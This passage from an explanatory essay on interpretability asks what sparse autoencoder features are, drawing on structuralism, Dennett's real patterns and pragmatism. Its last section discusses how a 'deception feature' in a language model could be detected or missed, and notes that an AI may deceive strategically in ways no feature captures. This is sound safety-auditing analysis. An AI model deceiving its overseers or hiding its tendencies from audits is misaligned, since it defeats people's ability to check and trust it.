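| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 4 | 3 and 0 | 4 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) | 5 and 0 | 1.8 and −2.4 | 4 |

Choosing a different pair of directions changes the strengths and how many of them are nonzero, but not the distance or the plane the points lie in. On this view, the choice of pair is a convention, like the choice to run the line of zero longitude through Greenwich.

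This would explain why dictionaries differ between seeds. Bhalla and colleagues argue that when a concept lies along a curve, different starting weights can produce "different but equally valid decompositions" of the same shape. It would also explain why the unstable GPT-2 latents changed from run to run but occupied much the same region. Nested features fit this explanation too, since the direction of "bird" can vary between equally accurate dictionaries while the plane containing "animal" and "bird" stays the same.

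*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* connects this position with structuralism, a view in the philosophy of science that goes back to Henri Poincaré. He observed that when one physical theory replaces another, scientists often give up the things the old theory described but keep its equations. Structuralists conclude that science gives us knowledge of the relations between things, but that we may be unable to know the nature of the things themselves. The paper contrasts structuralism with the common assumption, which it calls platonic, that the world has one privileged set of hidden factors for a representation to recover.

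An old objection to structuralism also applies here. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that if any relation is allowed, a collection of things can be given any structure its size permits, so learning that it has a certain structure tells us almost nothing. Sutter and colleagues proved a very similar result for networks. If the translation between network and algorithm is unrestricted, nearly any network matches any algorithm for its task. The structure researchers find can also depend on their choices. Bhalla and colleagues found their temperature curve by writing sentences that differed in temperature, and they say the word "manifold" is partly convention and partly hope.

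The standard reply to Newman is to count only certain relations. In a network, there is reason to prefer straight directions and flat subspaces to arbitrary relations, because later layers take weighted sums of an activation. Researchers can also test whether a structure affects the model, as Bhalla and colleagues did for temperature, and an invented relation would probably fail that test.

Treating latents as coordinates is a better answer to Newman than to the question of where one structure ends and the next begins. An analyst could count the number curve in Hindupur, Fel and Ba's small model as one structure or two, since the model used different parts of it for different tasks. The coordinate view therefore explains seed dependence well but leaves some of the uncertainty about how finely to divide the structures.

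### Several sets, each at its own grain

A third position is that a broad latent for San Francisco and eleven narrower ones can both describe real features. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of this kind of view in "Real Patterns" (1991). He printed a picture of black squares, made from 900 dots, several times with different amounts of random noise. In his view, the pattern is really there if someone could use it to describe the picture in fewer bits than a dot-by-dot list.

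The list takes 900 bits. If noise has changed 10% of the dots, it takes about

900 × H(0.1) = 422 bits

to say which ones, where H(p) is the average cost of an on-off value that is on with probability p. Describing the squares themselves adds only a little more. The pattern saves about half the message, so it is real even though the picture doesn't match it exactly. If noise has changed half the dots, the exceptions alone cost 900 bits, and the pattern has gone.

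Two people can find different patterns in the same picture, one simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few. Dennett argued that both patterns can be real, and that there need not be a deeper fact about which is right. Similarly, a dictionary of a million latents can describe the main outlines of a model's activity while one with 34 million adds detail, without either having to be the true set of features that the other approximates.

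Williams and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from biology. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single event when explaining how a circuit works, then explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both explanations describe mechanisms, and the lower level isn't more real than the higher one. They argue that researchers see feature splitting as a problem because they assume a network has "One True Decomposition", and that biology gives little support for this assumption.

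One objection to Dennett's test is that it counts too many things as real. Even when the model represents only colours and shapes, the nine latents for coloured shapes also describe its activations in far fewer bits than a list of numbers would. "Blue square" is therefore a real pattern by this test, but it may be a pattern in the pictures rather than a part of the model.

Dennett answers the general worry by requiring patterns to help us predict things. He compares an object's centre of gravity with the centre of the smallest sphere enclosing every sock he had ever lost. Both points are well defined, but only the first helps with prediction. A model's feature should help predict what happens when researchers change it, and the predictions should hold for new text. A "blue square" latent adds nothing to such predictions if the model's handling of blue squares can be predicted from how it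 handles blue things and squares separately. The requirement also excludes an absorbed "S" latent as a description of how the model represents first letters.

Pluralism works best for dictionaries of different sizes, because claims about a city and claims about its landmarks can both be true. It helps less with two sets of hue latents that are equally fine-grained but rotated relative to each other. A pluralist can call both sets real, but this adds little to saying that the circle of hues is real.

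Dennett's view also allows a pattern to be real when no single part of the system corresponds to it. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) use this view to defend the theories of grammar that linguists apply to language models. They compare grammar to belief. Most people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese, though they have never thought about it, so probably no particular item in their heads is this belief. The belief still helps predict what they will say. In the same way, a grammatical rule or another description of a language model's behaviour could be correct even if no SAE ever found a latent for it.

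### Features as useful descriptions

The most cautious position treats features as tools for describing a model, so nobody needs to decide whether the model really has them. Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing an SAE's dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space instead of a complete list of what the model uses. They describe finding features as looking for useful ways to divide that space into categories, which can be divided further. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

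Neither paper shows that there are no true features. Both studied the features that SAEs return, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Their advice would make sense even if a true set existed and SAEs were bad at finding it.

The best argument for the position is that researchers can now test whether a dictionary is useful, but not whether it contains the true set of features. They can check whether a latent detects a topic, whether editing it changes one fact without disturbing others, and whether a description of it predicts where it fires. Different dictionaries also work best for different tasks, which would be a problem if one of them had to be the correct one. The position resembles constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view in philosophy of science that a good theory has to get the observations right and that one can accept it without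 believing in everything it mentions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* lists constructive empiricism among its philosophical commitments.

Opinion among SAE researchers seems to have moved in this direction. Looking back on his 2024 essay, Smith writes that "SAE realism", his name for the belief that a model has true features for SAEs to find, used to be very widespread and is now much less so. He thinks he should have rejected it more confidently, and he now sees SAEs mainly as tools for exploring and debugging a model. This is one participant's impression, and the strongest theoretical case for true features appeared later, in October 2026.

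A realist can reply that the tools work because the features they find are really in the model. If removing one direction reliably stops a model from naming the first letter of a word, the simplest explanation is that the model stores the letter in that direction. A merely convenient description would be unlikely to predict the results of so many experiments.

Someone who thinks features are useful descriptions can accept that something in the network explains why a latent predicts well, without accepting that the latent corresponds to a separate part of the network. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the empty space in its middle. Engineers can use it to predict how the ring will balance, and this works because of how the metal is distributed, not because of anything at that point. Likewise, a weekday latent might predict a model's answers well because it points towards the middle of a circle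 that the model uses.

This is a fair reply, but it means the cautious position may differ little from Dennett's. He would count the centre of gravity as real because it is so useful for prediction. The practical risk is relying on a latent whose usefulness researchers have measured only on familiar text. A latent that detects a topic well in a test set may fail elsewhere, and knowing why it worked would help researchers predict when it will fail.

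### "The model has a deception feature"

These positions matter most when someone wants to use features to check whether a model is safe. A company might report that it had found a model's deception feature, or that it had listed all the features and none was dangerous. What these reports would mean depends on what features are:

| If features are... | "The model has a deception feature" means... | "This list of features is complete" means... |
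|---|---|---|
| one true set | deception is one of the model's basic parts | the list contains every basic part |
| coordinates on larger structures | some subspace or curve carries information about deception, and the latent is one way to describe it | the latents together cover every such structure |
| real at several grains | deception is a real pattern at a stated level of detail | nothing is missing at that level, though finer levels exist |
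| useful descriptions | the latent detects or changes deception well enough for a stated purpose | the list is sufficient for that purpose |

The claim about deception is hardest to defend on the first reading. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, point out that "deception" describes an agent in terms of its beliefs and intentions, while SAEs and similar methods look for variables in an algorithm. The hope is that one variable will match deception directly, which they call a "simple correspondence". Such a correspondence could exist, and researchers have found a single direction that controls whether some models refuse requests. But a model might deceive in many ways that share no variable, and then no search for the deception feature would succeed. Smith later suggested that a classifier trained to recognise one undesirable behaviour might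 not need such a correspondence.

On any reading, researchers would have to test the feature on known cases of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the necessary examples, because it is hard to be confident whether a model is being strategically deceptive or honest in a given case. Even if the feature passed such a test, Barez and colleagues warn that a feature researchers find and manipulate may be only one of many internal representations of the concept, so switching off "a deception feature" might not stop the model from deceiving. If one dictionary has no such latent, the model may still have the feature, since a dictionary of another size or type might contain the latent.

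Claims of completeness also face the problem that some of a model's behaviour may not depend on features. Smith argues that a large enough catalogue would describe a model fully only if the model computed everything with directions and each direction had a meaning that people could understand by itself. A variable that counts how many times a procedure has run could break the second condition, because it would be a real part of the computation but no pattern in the text would reveal what it was for.

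In his other example, a chess program can move knights correctly by looking up a stored rule or through many small habits that together produce only legal moves. In the second case the rule is tacit, and no latent would represent it. A tendency to deceive could be tacit in the same way, and then an auditor would not find it even on a perfect list of the model's features.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers discusses using an SAE to log which features are active at each stage of a model's processing, as a step towards a log of its thoughts. He allows that some features might carry information that is useful to the network but hard for people to interpret. Such a log could be valuable even if it is incomplete, as long as its readers know what it leaves out.

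Current dictionaries leave out a lot, whatever one thinks features are. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet may miss as much as a third of the variance in the model's activations, and an auditor who checked every latent for signs of deception would not have checked what they missed.
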